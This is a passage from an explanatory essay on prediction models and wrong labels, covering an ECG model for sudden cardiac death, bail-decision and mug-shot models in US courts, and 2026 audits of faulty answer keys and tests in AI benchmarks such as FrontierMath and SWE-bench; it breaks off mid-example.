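One referee thought the foreign tests were "forced", because both the patients and the outcomes differed from the Swedish ones, and suggested moving them to the supplement or dropping them. The authors added warnings about the differences but kept the tests in the main text. They argued that no single definition of sudden cardiac death is perfect, so it helps to have several with different faults. This is a good argument as long as the faults are different. If the model had only learned how Swedish doctors fill in death certificates, we wouldn't expect it to predict what American heart monitors record. But the three records could still share a fault. For example, very ill people might have worse outcomes in all three, whatever was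 wrong with their hearts.

The researchers checked for this with what they called a placebo test. If the model had learned specifically about arrhythmia, it should be bad at predicting cardiac arrests with other causes. In the earlier version, its AUC for those was 0.585, compared with 0.769 for arrhythmic arrests in Taiwan. The confidence interval for the lower figure was 0.545 to 0.662, so the model probably has some ability to predict non-arrhythmic arrests, but not much.

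The authors had originally flagged the top 1.8 per cent by predicted risk in every country. A referee also objected to this cut-off, because a hospital can't apply it without knowing how risk is distributed among its patients. The authors switched to the same absolute level of predicted risk everywhere. In the earlier version, that level flagged 22.6 per cent of the American recordings. Those recordings had a high rate of arrhythmia, 10.9 per cent a year, but a hospital would have trouble following up more than a fifth of its ECG patients.

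### When the label may be wrong

A referee also found it odd that the model in the version under review predicted dangerous arrhythmias better in the United States (AUC 0.792) than in Sweden (0.743), where the team had trained it. The team's main explanation was that American patients vary more in how ill they are, which makes them easier to rank. The standard deviation of predicted risk was 4.1 percentage points among the American recordings and 0.9 among the Swedish ones.

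The other explanation was that some of the model's apparent errors in Sweden were correct predictions of arrhythmias that nobody recorded. American hospitals are paid more when they document these arrhythmias, so they have more reason to look for them. Suppose ten of 100 flagged patients in each country have a dangerous arrhythmia, and doctors record eight of them in the United States but only three in Sweden. The model would then seem to be right 8 per cent of the time in the United States and 3 per cent in Sweden, though its predictions are equally good in both.

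Missing labels have much less effect on an AUC, however. Suppose Swedish patients really had arrhythmias as often as the American ones, after 3.84 per cent of recordings, and that doctors noted them after only 0.94 per cent, with chance deciding which. Then about 2.9 per cent of the recordings labelled free of arrhythmia would be mislabelled. The model would rank a recorded case above one of these only half the time, so an AUC of 0.792 would fall to

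0.971 × 0.792 + 0.029 × 0.5 ≈ 0.78

This is well above 0.743, so random gaps in the records can't explain most of the difference, though gaps concentrated among the highest-risk patients could explain more of it.

Another referee suspected that the model was flagging deaths that no defibrillator could prevent. In the riskiest Swedish groups, sudden deaths rose sharply but recorded arrhythmias did not rise as much. The authors replied that a patient who dies before anyone attaches a monitor leaves no record of an arrhythmia. They reproduced the pattern in a simulation where doctors tested the riskiest tenth of patients about 10 per cent less often, which shows only that their explanation could be right. They also tried to compare how often the two countries monitor patients' hearts, but found records of portable monitors for only a handful of Swedish patients. The revised paper mentions both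 explanations.

The labels could plausibly be wrong where the model's predictions differ from them, because doctors can easily miss a brief arrhythmia. But anyone could defend a model's apparent errors this way. Confirming the explanation would take continuous recordings from patients with a high predicted risk but no arrhythmia in their records.

### Morphing a low-risk heartbeat into a high-risk one

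A risk score doesn't tell a cardiologist what to look for. A common tool, the saliency map, highlights the parts of a trace that influenced the score most, but doesn't show how a riskier trace would differ there. Obermeyer and colleagues used *generative morphing*, which changes a real heartbeat gradually until the model rates it as dangerous. Scientific American and Code & Cure describe the procedure, which works roughly as follows:

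1. A second network, a variational autoencoder, learns to compress heartbeats into short lists of numbers and to rebuild heartbeats from them. It can then draw realistic new heartbeats from new lists.
2. The researchers take a heartbeat from a low-risk patient and compress it into its list, z.
3. The autoencoder draws the heartbeat for z, and the first network gives it a risk score.
4. The program changes z slightly in the direction that raises the score.
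5. It repeats the third and fourth steps, up to several thousand times, and the successive drawings form a film of a heartbeat becoming riskier.

If D(z) is the drawing for z and r is the risk score, a step of this kind can be written as

new z = z + ε × ∇r(D(z))

where ∇r(D(z)) is the direction of change in z that raises the risk fastest and ε is a small number that sets the size of the step. The autoencoder matters because a program that could alter the trace freely might raise the score with tiny distortions that no heart would produce, much as strange positions fooled the Go programs.

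The tall spike in the middle of a normal heartbeat on an ECG is the *QRS complex*, which appears as the electrical signal spreads through the lower chambers of the heart. The trace rises to a peak (the R wave), often drops below the baseline (the S wave) and then returns to it. A standard ECG has 12 *leads*, each showing the same activity from a different angle. The lead called aVL shows the heart from the upper left.

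The films showed some changes that cardiologists already associate with heart disease. The overall direction of the electrical signal tilted to the left, and the R wave failed to grow as it normally does from one chest lead to the next. The method found these changes without help, which is reassuring. The films also showed an unfamiliar change in lead aVL, where the end of the R wave became slurred and the trace sank slowly back to the baseline instead of making the sharp dip of the S wave. Changxin Lai, a biomedical engineer who refereed the paper, told Scientific American that generations of cardiologists had studied ECGs for more than 100 years.

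A morph shows which changes to a trace raise a model's score, but those changes may not occur in patients. *ExECG* (2026), a paper on software for explaining ECG models, gives an example involving atrial fibrillation, a common irregular rhythm. Altering a trace raised the model's estimated probability of atrial fibrillation from 0.0005 to 0.7712, but may also have introduced irregular shapes not directly attributable to the condition. The slur therefore needed checking in real recordings.

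The researchers measured the slur with two numbers that anyone can calculate from an ECG. The *first difference* measures how steeply the trace changes during the QRS complex, and the *second difference* measures how sharply it bends. Both should be lower when the trace is slurred. A referee objected that a missing S wave in aVL often accompanies left axis deviation, the known leftward tilt, and asked how much the new sign added. In reply, the researchers included measures of both the slur and the tilt in a regression that also allowed for heart rate and the standard ECG intervals. In aVL, a change of one standard deviation in the first difference had a slightly larger association with sudden cardiac death than the same change in the tilt (0.101 against 0.082 in the regression's units). The second difference in aVL had a weaker association, 0.035, which could have been due to chance. The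 slur seems to add some information beyond the tilt, but the evidence in aVL comes mainly from the first difference.

### How much of the model's knowledge people have recovered

A referee found it surprising that a change in a single lead could matter so much, and asked how well the other leads did alone. The authors trained 12 new models, each on one lead. Their AUCs ranged from 0.78 to 0.82, compared with 0.84 for the full model of that version. The aVL model had an AUC of 0.79, in the lower half of the 12. No single lead was nearly as good as all 12 together at finding the patients at greatest risk. Among the 1.8 per cent of recordings that each model scored highest, sudden cardiac death followed 3.0 per cent for the aVL model and 6.1 per cent for the full model.

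The two measurements of slurring also worked about as well in most other leads as in aVL. The researchers wrote that this "challenged our prior belief", because the change in aVL had looked so striking. They now suspect a diffuse process in the heart muscle that people happen to see most easily in aVL.

What people can see is much weaker than the model. These are the figures for the version the referees reviewed:

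| Method of ranking recordings | AUC | Sudden cardiac death within a year, top 1.8% |
|---|---|---|
| No ranking | 0.50 | 0.5% |
| First difference in aVL | 0.58 | 1.4% |
| Second difference in aVL | 0.58 | 1.6% |
| Model using aVL only | 0.79 | 3.0% |
| Full model | 0.84 | 6.1% |

The group identified by the slur, measured this way, has about three times the average risk, while the group identified by the full model has nearly 12 times the average. Most of the model's predictive power therefore remains unexplained, even within aVL. Some of it must come from signs that cardiologists already knew, and some may come from better ways of measuring the slur. The authors say they chose the two measurements to suggest hypotheses about the heart, not for their predictive power.

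This fits Ludwig and Mullainathan's argument, in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, that producing new hypotheses from data is valuable in itself. (Mullainathan also co-wrote the ECG paper.) The leading hypothesis is that the electrical signal breaks up as it passes through damaged muscle. Magnetic resonance scans of some of the high-risk patients showed subtle, widespread scarring. But Obermeyer describes the link as preliminary, and nobody has yet confirmed it by examining tissue.

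Other researchers can look for the slur in their own ECGs, but they can't easily test the full model because the authors did not release its weights, the numbers that determine its predictions. A referee was disappointed, since the weights contain nothing that would identify a patient. The authors said they would prefer to release the weights but were unsure how European data protection law would apply, and hoped to reconsider after publication.

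### Whether a defibrillator would help

A person can be at high risk of sudden death without being someone a defibrillator would save. The authors tried to estimate the benefit from patients who already had one, using a regression of the form

death = a + b × H + c × D + d × (H × D)

where H is 1 for patients with a high-risk ECG and D is 1 for patients with a defibrillator. The coefficient b is the extra risk that goes with the ECG, and c is the difference between low-risk patients with and without a device. The one of interest is d, which measures whether high-risk patients with a device die less often than those two facts would suggest. In the published version, they were 54.4 per cent less likely to die than expected. The earlier estimate was 60.3 per cent.

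One referee noticed that in the same table defibrillators seemed to increase sudden cardiac death while reducing deaths overall. The authors attributed this to selection. Doctors give defibrillators to patients they believe are at risk of sudden death, often for reasons that neither the ECG score nor the ejection fraction captures, so those patients die suddenly more often than others with the same score. The authors added that their method gave a result close to that of the randomised trials when applied to patients with a reduced ejection fraction.

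This check is useful, but it tests the method on a different group. Doctors are also unlikely to operate on someone they expect to die soon of cancer, which makes people with devices look healthier than people without them. That bias could be stronger or weaker among patients with high-risk ECGs. The estimate is also nearly twice the average 28 per cent reduction in the older trials. Better targeting or selection bias might explain the difference. The authors warned about unmeasured differences between patients and wrote that randomised trials will be needed.

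Sumeet Chugh, who directs a centre for preventing cardiac arrest at Cedars-Sinai in Los Angeles and had no part in the study, told Scientific American that much more research is needed before doctors use such findings to choose patients for defibrillators. Obermeyer, who co-founded a company that supplies health data for AI, also advises against giving patients defibrillators based on the score alone. He suggests using it to decide who should have further tests, which would pose much less risk to the many flagged patients who will never have an arrhythmia.

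ECG models can be tested in randomised trials. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* reports a trial of a different model, which alerted doctors to patients with high-risk ECGs. Among those patients, 0.2 per cent died of cardiac causes in the group with alerts and 2.4 per cent in the group without. Cardiac death was a secondary outcome, and the size of the reduction is very uncertain, with a confidence interval of 44 to 99 per cent. The trial provides no direct evidence about the slur or about defibrillators.

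Obermeyer told Congress in December 2025 that his team was starting to test its model with Providence, a large American health system, and a heart institute in Montana. HCPLive's *New AI Tool May Effectively Predict Sudden Cardiac Arrest Risk* (2026) describes a plan to notify patients with high-risk ECGs and offer them a patch that records the heart continuously. In November 2026, *ИИ научился предсказывать внезапную смерть* (2026), on the Russian technology site iXBT, still described work of this kind, with partners in Sweden, the United States and Taiwan, as the next stage. The patches could catch some of the arrhythmias that Obermeyer's team believes Swedish doctors missed. For a fair comparison, patients the model did not flag would have to wear them too, because wearing a monitor for weeks makes a recorded arrhythmia more likely.

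## Bail decisions: what judges respond to and what defendants do

Unlike a cardiologist's prediction, a judge's bail decision determines whether the predicted outcome can happen, because a defendant can miss a court date only if released. Police in the United States make more than 10 million arrests a year. A judge usually decides within 24 to 48 hours of an arrest whether the defendant will wait for trial in jail or at home. The case typically takes another two to four months, long enough for a jailed defendant to lose a job or a released one to commit a crime.

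Economists have used court records to train some models to predict what defendants do after release and others to predict what judges decide. Both kinds of model can reveal factors that nobody had considered, but a factor that predicts a judge's decision may be unrelated to how the defendant will behave.

### Predicting what defendants do

By law, bail decisions should depend on the risk that a released defendant will flee or be arrested again. In New York City, they should depend only on the risk that the defendant will fail to appear in court. *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024) describes this risk as intrinsically hard to predict, even for experienced judges, because people in general reason poorly about probabilities.

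Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, compared New York's judges with a model, using more than 750,000 release decisions made between 2008 and 2013. The model used the current charge, the defendant's prior record and age to predict failure to appear, which is what New York's judges had to predict. In a simulation where the model chose whom to release, failures to appear, which the researchers call "crime", fell by up to almost 25 per cent with the same number of people in jail. Alternatively, the city could have jailed about 42 per cent fewer people with no more failures to appear.

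Judges were already familiar with all the predictors, so the algorithm's gain came from weighing them better, much as in Meehl's comparisons of experts with formulas. Researchers in those comparisons could usually check both forecasts against the same outcomes, but in bail decisions nobody knows whether the defendants whom judges jailed would have come to court.

### Outcomes that nobody can observe

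This is the problem of selective labels, and it can mislead badly. Suppose, as a made-up example, that 100 defendants look identical in the court's database. Fifty of them have relatives in the courtroom, which the judge can see but no clerk records. If released, 5 of those 50 would miss their court date, compared with 20 of the other 50. The judge releases everyone with relatives present and jails everyone else.

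| | With relatives present | Without | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Would miss court if released | 5 (10%) | 20 (40%) | 25 (25%) |
| Judge's decision | Release | Jail | |
| Outcomes in the data | 5 missed, 45 came | None | 5 missed, 45 came |

A model trained on these records predicts that such defendants will miss court 10 per cent of the time. The judge then appears to have jailed 50 low-risk people for no reason. If the city followed the model and released them all, missed court dates would rise from 5 to 25.

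The city wants to know P(Y = 1 | X), the chance that a defendant with recorded characteristics X will miss court. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) explain in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that a model trained on the recorded outcomes instead estimates P(Y = 1 | X, D = 1), where D = 1 means that the judge released the defendant. The two are equal only if, among defendants with the same X, the judge's decision is unrelated to their risk of missing court, but judges try to base the decision on that risk.

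Kleinberg and colleagues avoided part of this problem by using differences in leniency between judges. Cases in New York go largely to whichever judge is on shift, so over many cases a lenient judge and a strict one see similar defendants. Suppose each sees 100. The lenient judge releases 90, of whom 18 miss court, and the strict judge releases 80, of whom 15 miss court. The model then picks the ten riskiest of the lenient judge's 90 to jail as well. All 90 were released, so their outcomes are known and nobody has to guess what a jailed person would have done. If six of the model's ten missed court, then 12 of the remaining 80 did, compared with 15 of the strict judge's 80, and the model would have chosen the extra ten better than the strict judge did.

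This is a fair test of whom to jail next, but the lenient judge has already jailed ten people, perhaps for reasons missing from the database. It therefore tests the model only as an addition to a judge's decisions, and provides little evidence about replacing judges. The headline figures come from a simulation that keeps the jail population constant but changes who is in it. The model must therefore release some people whom judges jailed, and the researchers had to estimate how those people would have behaved. This makes the headline figures less certain than the comparison between judges.

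Differences in leniency between judges don't help where every judge makes the same decision. A standard correction gives more weight to released defendants who resemble the jailed ones. If judges release one in ten defendants of some type, each released defendant counts ten times. The correction can't work for a type of defendant that judges never release, because there are no released defendants to weight. De-Arteaga and colleagues give the example of New Hampshire, where people arrested for murder may be ineligible for release. A model can still produce a risk score for them, but only by extrapolating from people accused of other crimes.

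More recently, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024) used the assignment of judges in New York to correct their models for the missing outcomes, which made the predictions of misconduct more accurate. They also removed a form of discrimination that arises when predictors differ systematically between groups of people who would behave the same way. Leaving race out of the data doesn't prevent this discrimination, because other recorded facts, such as past arrests, can differ by race among people who pose the same risk.

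### Aims that the target leaves out

A judge might reasonably disagree with a model even if it perfectly predicted who will miss court. Suppose one defendant, charged with shoplifting, has a 30 per cent risk of missing court and cares for two small children. Another has a 20 per cent risk but has threatened a witness. Releasing the parent and jailing the other defendant is a mistake if the only criterion is the risk of missing court, but it may not be a mistake by any other criterion.

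Kleinberg and colleagues call this the problem of *omitted payoffs*, meaning that the decision-maker may care about outcomes that the target leaves out. The child-abuse hotline had a similar gap between target and goal. The researchers checked whether judges might be accepting missed court dates to prevent violence, but the simulated gains covered every category of crime they examined, including violent crime. They also checked whether judges might be trying to avoid worsening racial inequality, and found that the model could reduce crime and racial disparities in jailing at the same time. These checks make several defences of the judges less plausible, but they can't rule out an aim that nobody thought to measure, such as keeping a parent at home.

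Another approach is to ask whether any reasonable set of aims could reconcile a judge's decisions with accurate beliefs about risk. One judge might release people with up to a 20 per cent risk of missing court and another might accept up to 40 per cent, and both could be right about the risks. But suppose a judge jails a group with a 15 per cent risk and releases a group with a 35 per cent risk. If mistakes are equally serious in both groups, no attitude to risk explains that pattern, so the judge must be misjudging who is risky.

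Ashesh Rambachan, an economist at MIT, applied a test of this kind to 758,027 New York decisions. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* quotes his estimate that at least 20 per cent of the judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct from defendants' characteristics. According to The Jerusalem Post, these characteristics include race, age and prior behaviour. The test requires an assumption about which characteristics could make one mistake worse than another, and a judge who considers a defendant's duties as a parent might object to that assumption. Rambachan stresses that replacing judges with algorithms wouldn't necessarily be better, since that depends on the justice system's goals.

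### Predicting what judges do

Ludwig and Mullainathan, who both worked on the New York study, later trained a model to predict whether the judge would jail a defendant, rather than what the defendant would do if released. This avoids selective labels because the court records a decision in every case. Accuracy then means matching judges' decisions, so if judges jail people for bad reasons, an accurate model has to reproduce the effect of those reasons.

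Their data came from Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, which includes Charlotte. They downloaded 81,166 arrests from 2017 to 2020 and kept 51,751 after excluding cases with missing mug shots and other problems. They trained the models on 22,696 cases and reported results on another 9,604. They also kept a lockbox of 19,009 cases, as the ECG researchers had done, and opened it only after the journal had accepted the paper. The main findings held up in the lockbox cases.

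Judges jailed 23.3 per cent of defendants in the test cases. One model used the charge, prior record, age and sex, and a neural network used only the pixels of the mug shot. Combined, they predicted the decisions with an AUC of 0.780. The mug shot alone reached 0.625. Since guessing gives 0.5, the face accounts for

(0.625 − 0.5) / (0.780 − 0.5) = 44.6%

of the predictive power. Measured by R², the share of variation explained, the figure is 0.03 / 0.11, or about 27 per cent. This is the basis for the claim that the face accounts for up to half of the predictable variation in jailing. But most of the variation was not predictable. All the information together explained about 11 per cent of it, and the face about 3 per cent.

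Judges jailed the quarter of defendants with the highest face scores 20.4 percentage points more often than the quarter with the lowest. That is a large effect for something no statute mentions. The difference in jailing rates between people arrested for violent and non-violent offences was only 4.8 points.

The face scores were strongly related to sex, and also to skin tone and to how attractive, competent, dominant and trustworthy people thought a defendant looked. Together with age, race and ordinary people's guesses about whom a judge would jail, these known features explained 22.3 per cent of the variation in the scores. When Ludwig and Mullainathan held all of them constant, the relationship between face score and jailing weakened by only about 11 per cent, so the unexplained variation was not all noise. The network had detected something else in the photographs, which nobody could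 yet identify.

### How people named two facial features

The researchers made pairs of artificial mug shots using the morphing method described for heartbeats, changing a realistic face until the predicted chance of jailing rose or fell. In one pair, the predicted chance rose from 13 to 41 per cent. Real photographs would have been less useful because any two people's faces differ in many ways unrelated to jailing.

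The researchers worried that they might read their own theories into the morphed faces, so they paid people recruited online to look at the pairs and say what differed. To test this method, they first morphed faces by age, without telling the viewers what was changing. The viewers picked the older face 97.8 per cent of the time, and 81.5 per cent of their descriptions concerned age or hair colour.

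They then followed these steps for jailing:

1. Fifty-four people each saw 50 pairs and guessed which face had the higher risk of jail. They learned the right answer after each guess and earned money for being correct.
2. They began close to chance and reached 67 per cent correct after 30 pairs. People who did the same task with real mug shots managed only 51.4 per cent, even after practice.
3. The viewers described the differences in their own words. Three research assistants who didn't know the findings sorted the descriptions into categories. Nearly 40 per cent of viewers had mentioned how *well-groomed* the person looked.
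4. Another 343 people rated the real mug shots for grooming on a nine-point scale, so that the researchers could check whether the feature predicted the network's scores and the judges' decisions.
5. To find a second feature, the researchers trained a new network on pairs of jailed and released defendants with matching grooming and skin tone. They repeated the procedure with its morphs, and about 22 per cent of viewers mentioned a wide, full or *heavy* face.

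Judges jailed defendants less often if they were well-groomed or heavy-faced. The jailing rate was 2.0 percentage points lower when grooming was one standard deviation higher, and 2.8 points lower when heaviness was one standard deviation higher.

Grooming was hard to rate, and two people's ratings of the same photograph had a correlation of only 0.14. Each test photograph had about 11 ratings. By the usual formula, the averages of two such sets should correlate at about 0.64, which is usable but still noisy. The true relationship between grooming and jailing may therefore be stronger than the measured one.

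### Whether the features were new

Adding the two features to what researchers already knew modestly improved predictions of judges' decisions. The table shows the share of variation in those decisions that each set of information explains, adjusted for the number of variables.

| Information from the mug shot | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people's guesses | 0.25% |
| Well-groomed and heavy-faced | 0.61% |
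| Known features, such as sex, skin tone and apparent competence | 1.62% |
| All of the above | 2.18% |
| The network's face score | 3.31% |
| All of the above and the face score | 3.87% |

The finding about heavy faces is more solid than the one about grooming. With the known features held constant, the relationship for heavy faces hardly changed, but the one for grooming fell by about half and was no longer significant at the 5 per cent level. People who look unkempt may also look less competent, so a psychologist might say that grooming was partly known already. As with the ECG model, most of what the network detects in faces remains unnamed. The new and known features together explained only about 27 per cent of the variation in its face scores.

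Ludwig and Mullainathan interviewed 15 staff at a public defender's office and a legal aid society to see whether people who work in the courts already knew that judges respond to grooming and heavy faces. Asked how judges decide, the staff talked about criminal records, judges who misunderstand the law and judges who don't appreciate defendants' circumstances. Before seeing any photos, the only aspect of appearance they mentioned was race. After looking at pairs of real mug shots, a few mentioned grooming and one mentioned something like a heavy face.

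Over 360 guesses, these practitioners predicted judges' decisions about as well as the network did, each explaining about 1.7 per cent of the variation. Together they explained 3.4 per cent, whereas combining them would have added little if both had relied on the same cues. The network's predictions therefore seem to reflect something the practitioners didn't know, and the practitioners also seem to have noticed something those predictions didn't capture. Both conclusions are tentative because the test involved only 15 people.

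It is also unclear whether judges respond to grooming or heaviness themselves. An unkempt defendant may be ill, poor or using drugs. The researchers asked people to rate the photographs for signs of mental illness and poverty, and they also accounted for drug charges. The two features still predicted jailing, but a photograph is a poor guide to illness, poverty or drug use.

In a separate experiment, Ludwig and Mullainathan randomly altered artificial faces, attached random criminal histories and asked online participants whom they would jail. Participants more often chose the less groomed and less heavy faces. The effects were as large as raising a defendant's predicted risk of rearrest by four and six percentile points. Because the alterations were random, the faces had no systematic link to the criminal histories, but the participants weren't judges and their decisions were hypothetical.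 Ludwig and Mullainathan suggest testing the effects in real courts by varying the screen size when defendants appear by video, or by changing defendants' grooming before their hearings.

### Explaining a decision and justifying it

Ludwig and Mullainathan distinguish their result from phrenology, the discredited practice of reading character from the shape of the head. They claim that a defendant's face predicts what the judge will do, which doesn't mean it predicts what the defendant will do. They also tried to test whether judges respond to faces because faces provide some information about risk.

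For every 10-point rise in a defendant's face score, judges jailed about 7.0 points more often. For every 10-point rise in predicted risk of rearrest, they jailed about 6.1 points more often. If the face mattered to judges only as a sign of risk, then a 10-point rise in face score would have to go with a rise in risk of

10 × 0.696 / 0.610 ≈ 11.4 points

Among released defendants, it was associated with a rise of only 6.1 points in rearrest. By this calculation, the information in defendants' faces about rearrest could account for a little over half of the judges' response, so judges reacted more strongly than that information warranted.

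Selective labels return here, because the 6.1 comes only from people whom judges released. The face might be a much better guide to risk among the 23.3 per cent they jailed. For the overall figure to reach 11.4, the corresponding rise among jailed defendants, A, would have to satisfy

0.767 × 6.1 + 0.233 × A = 11.4

so A would be about 28.8 points, nearly five times the figure for released defendants. Jailed people with faces in the highest-scoring quarter would then be 59 points likelier to be rearrested than those in the lowest. The difference between people arrested for felonies and for lesser crimes is only 7.8 points, so a gap of 59 is hard to believe.

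Ludwig and Mullainathan tentatively conclude that the judges are making errors. Error seems the more likely explanation, though the calculation has weaknesses. Rearrest depends on whom the police choose to arrest, and officers may respond to faces too. Judges also hear from lawyers, police and sometimes relatives, so they may know about risks that the researchers' predictions leave out. Judges may care about flight as well as rearrest, and leaving that out of the calculation could explain part of the gap.

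If the calculation had instead shown that heavy-faced people were less likely to be rearrested, by as much as judges assumed, it would have meant that the judges were predicting accurately, but not that a thin face is a good reason to jail someone. The researchers acknowledge an argument that using the face is never ethical. A factor that explains judges' decisions may therefore not predict the outcome, and even one that does may not be a reason the law should accept.

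*Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) used New York's assignment of judges to estimate the average risk of misconduct among white and Black defendants, including those in jail. About two-thirds of the gap in release rates came from judges treating defendants differently by race when their risk was the same. Race would help a model predict whom judges jail, and this would be evidence of a problem with their decisions.

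Ludwig and Mullainathan point out that a model of judges may nevertheless do better than the judges themselves, because human decisions are noisy. A judge who usually follows a sensible rule may depart from it after a run of difficult cases. A model trained on thousands of decisions tends to average out these departures and learn the rule. But it would also learn any consistent prejudice, such as a preference for tidy defendants, because averaging does not remove it.

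### Using machines to suggest hypotheses

Ludwig and Mullainathan used bail mainly to illustrate a general method for generating hypotheses. Other researchers had already trained models to predict how people play games or choose between lotteries, then inspected the models for insights. With that approach, it is hard to know how much of an insight came from the model rather than from a clever researcher. Ludwig and Mullainathan had outsiders name the differences, which makes their procedure easier to repeat.

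The procedure needs a behaviour that people have recorded many times, rich data such as images or text, and a way to generate realistic variations. Researchers choose the data, and the model can find only what is in them. For example, an earlier study found that judges' decisions vary with whether their favourite football team has just lost. No model could have discovered this from court records unless somebody had added the football results. The people who view the variations then have to put the difference into words, so the procedure can't produce a concept that people don't yet have. Ludwig and Mullainathan speculated that language models able to read images, such as GPT-4, might eventually take over the naming.

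How people can use such a hypothesis depends on what the model was trained to predict. The ECG network was trained to predict deaths, so a slurred wave that raises its score may be a reason to examine the patient. If an unkempt beard raises the mug shot network's score, that is a reason to look at how the judge makes decisions, because that network was trained to predict judges' decisions.

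## Test answers marked wrong that were right

Labels can be wrong even for mathematics problems, where people expect far fewer mistakes than in a judge's bail decisions. Developers compare language models, the systems behind chat assistants, on *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of problems with an answer key or an automatic test for each one. In 2026, audits of three prominent benchmarks found that many of the keys and tests were faulty, and that some answers marked wrong had been right. The mistakes were in these labels, and nobody disputed the goal of finding out whether a model could solve the problems.

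### Errors in a mathematics benchmark

The research organisation Epoch AI launched the mathematics test FrontierMath in 2024, with funding from OpenAI. Its problems are unpublished and typically take expert mathematicians hours or days. A program compares each submitted answer with the recorded one. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) reported that mathematicians had reviewed every problem. A second review, of a random subsample, found errors in about one problem in 20.

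In January 2026 Epoch AI corrected the wording of PLD1, a public sample problem. Several models had been giving the right answer to the problem as written, according to the changelog in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. The recorded answer was presumably for the problem the author had meant to write.

Epoch also found faults in two problems from Tier 4, the hardest part of the benchmark. The grading program for one was faulty, so Epoch re-graded the old answers and found that five versions of OpenAI's models had solved it. The other problem was misstated, and Epoch gave the corrected version only to models that had scored above 10 per cent on Tier 4. Two of them solved it. Each problem was worth about two percentage points, because the private set had only 48 problems. Weaker models had no chance to gain those points, though few probably would have.

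In May, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that a much larger, AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed most of the flags were valid, but promised new scores only after a thorough human review. The corrected version came out on 12 June. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, addressing errors in 42 per cent of the original 350.

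AI therefore helped to flag the errors, and people reviewed the flags before Epoch changed any scores. It isn't clear how many errors people found without AI. The review was still under way in May, so the rise from a third to 42 per cent could have come from AI's flags or from errors people found themselves.

The earlier estimate of one in 20 was far too low. FrontierMath had about 180 problems in late 2024, and the problems added since then are unlikely to explain the difference. If only nine of the first 180 had errors, 138 of the 170 added later must have had them. The second reviewers in 2024 more likely missed many errors, which is understandable when a single problem can take days to solve.

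Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors "small but critical". It reports that all the models scored higher on the corrected version and that their ranking stayed similar. The faulty problems had made the models look worse at mathematics than they were.

### Tests that reject working code

Tasks in programming benchmarks usually have no single right answer, because programmers can fix the same bug in many ways. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from the history of open-source software. The model gets a description of a bug and the code as it was before a person fixed it. The model's fix counts as correct if it passes hidden tests that came with the original fix.

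Such tests can require details of the original fix that are not in the description. OpenAI had tried to remove tasks with this problem when it created the benchmark in 2024. Three software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidate tasks, and OpenAI kept 500.

Progress on the benchmark had slowed by early 2026, with the best score rising only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of whether the models or the tasks were causing the remaining failures. The company selected 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently over 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team checked every flaw they reported.

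The reviewers found serious flaws in 82 of these tasks (59.4 per cent). In 49, the tests accepted only one way of writing the fix. In 26, they checked for features that weren't in the description. The other seven had miscellaneous faults.

One task was to make a diagram-drawing tool show the types that programmers had declared in their code. The hidden tests required a function called get_annotation, but that name did not appear in the task description. A fix that drew correct diagrams would still fail if its function had another name. In another task, the tests covered three bugs, but the description mentioned only one.

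In this audit, o3's failures showed the engineers where to look, but the engineers themselves found the flaws and decided which ones were serious.

The 59.4 per cent applies only to the audited tasks, which OpenAI chose because o3 had trouble with them. The audit didn't cover 362 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The 82 flawed tasks it found make up 16.4 per cent of the 500. If no model could pass those 82, the highest possible score would be 83.6 per cent, only 2.7 points above the best models' 80.9.

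However, some models passed tasks that should have been almost impossible, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 of them. One required a setting called edit_only, which the task description didn't explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning raised the possibility that this setting had been added in a later version of the software. OpenAI took this as a sign that the model's training data included information about the fix. It then used GPT-5 to question models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and each could reproduce details of some tasks or their original fixes.

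A model that has memorized the original fix can pass a faulty test, while a model that solves the problem independently may fail it. Reviewing only the failures will reveal correct solutions that were rejected, but not passes that came from memorization.

### A second programming benchmark

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks. In July 2026 it withdrew that advice, after the audit described in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. Models played a much larger part this time:

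1. An automated filter looked at the instructions, the models' attempts and the tests for the 731 public tasks, and flagged 286 as possibly broken.
2. AI agents investigated the flagged tasks. They could run the tests and read the surrounding code, which helped them tell a vague instruction from one that nobody could have followed. After several rounds, a researcher read their summaries and judged 200 tasks to be broken.
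3. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task. They judged 249 to be broken.

OpenAI estimates that about 30 per cent of the tasks are broken. The engineers had to form their own view from the description, the tests and the original fix before they looked at the filter's analysis or the model's attempt. This made them less likely to defer to either, though they could still have treated the original fix as the only correct one.

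The largest disagreement was over tests lenient enough to let incomplete fixes pass. Engineers chose this as the most common issue for 9.4 per cent of the benchmark, compared with 4.1 per cent for the agents and researcher. Such tests make a model look better than it is, the opposite effect of the strict ones.

The best models passed 80.3 per cent of the tasks, or about 587. If 200 tasks are broken, only 531 are sound, so a model with that score must have passed at least 56 broken ones. The engineers counted more broken tasks, which raises that minimum to 105. Some of those passes may be complete fixes that happened to satisfy an unreasonable test, but others may be incomplete or recalled from memory.

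### The bias from checking only disagreements

Rechecking an answer key only where a good model disagrees with it favours the model, even if every correction is right. Researchers who evaluate diagnostic tests call this practice *discrepant analysis*. The same bias can affect a study that aims to replace a medical reference standard.

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items, and the answer key is wrong on 100 of them. The model is right on 700 of the 900 items with a correct key. On the other 100, it is right on 60, gives the same wrong answer as the key on 30, and gives a different wrong answer on 10. Reviewers then check, without error, every item where the model's answer differs from the key.

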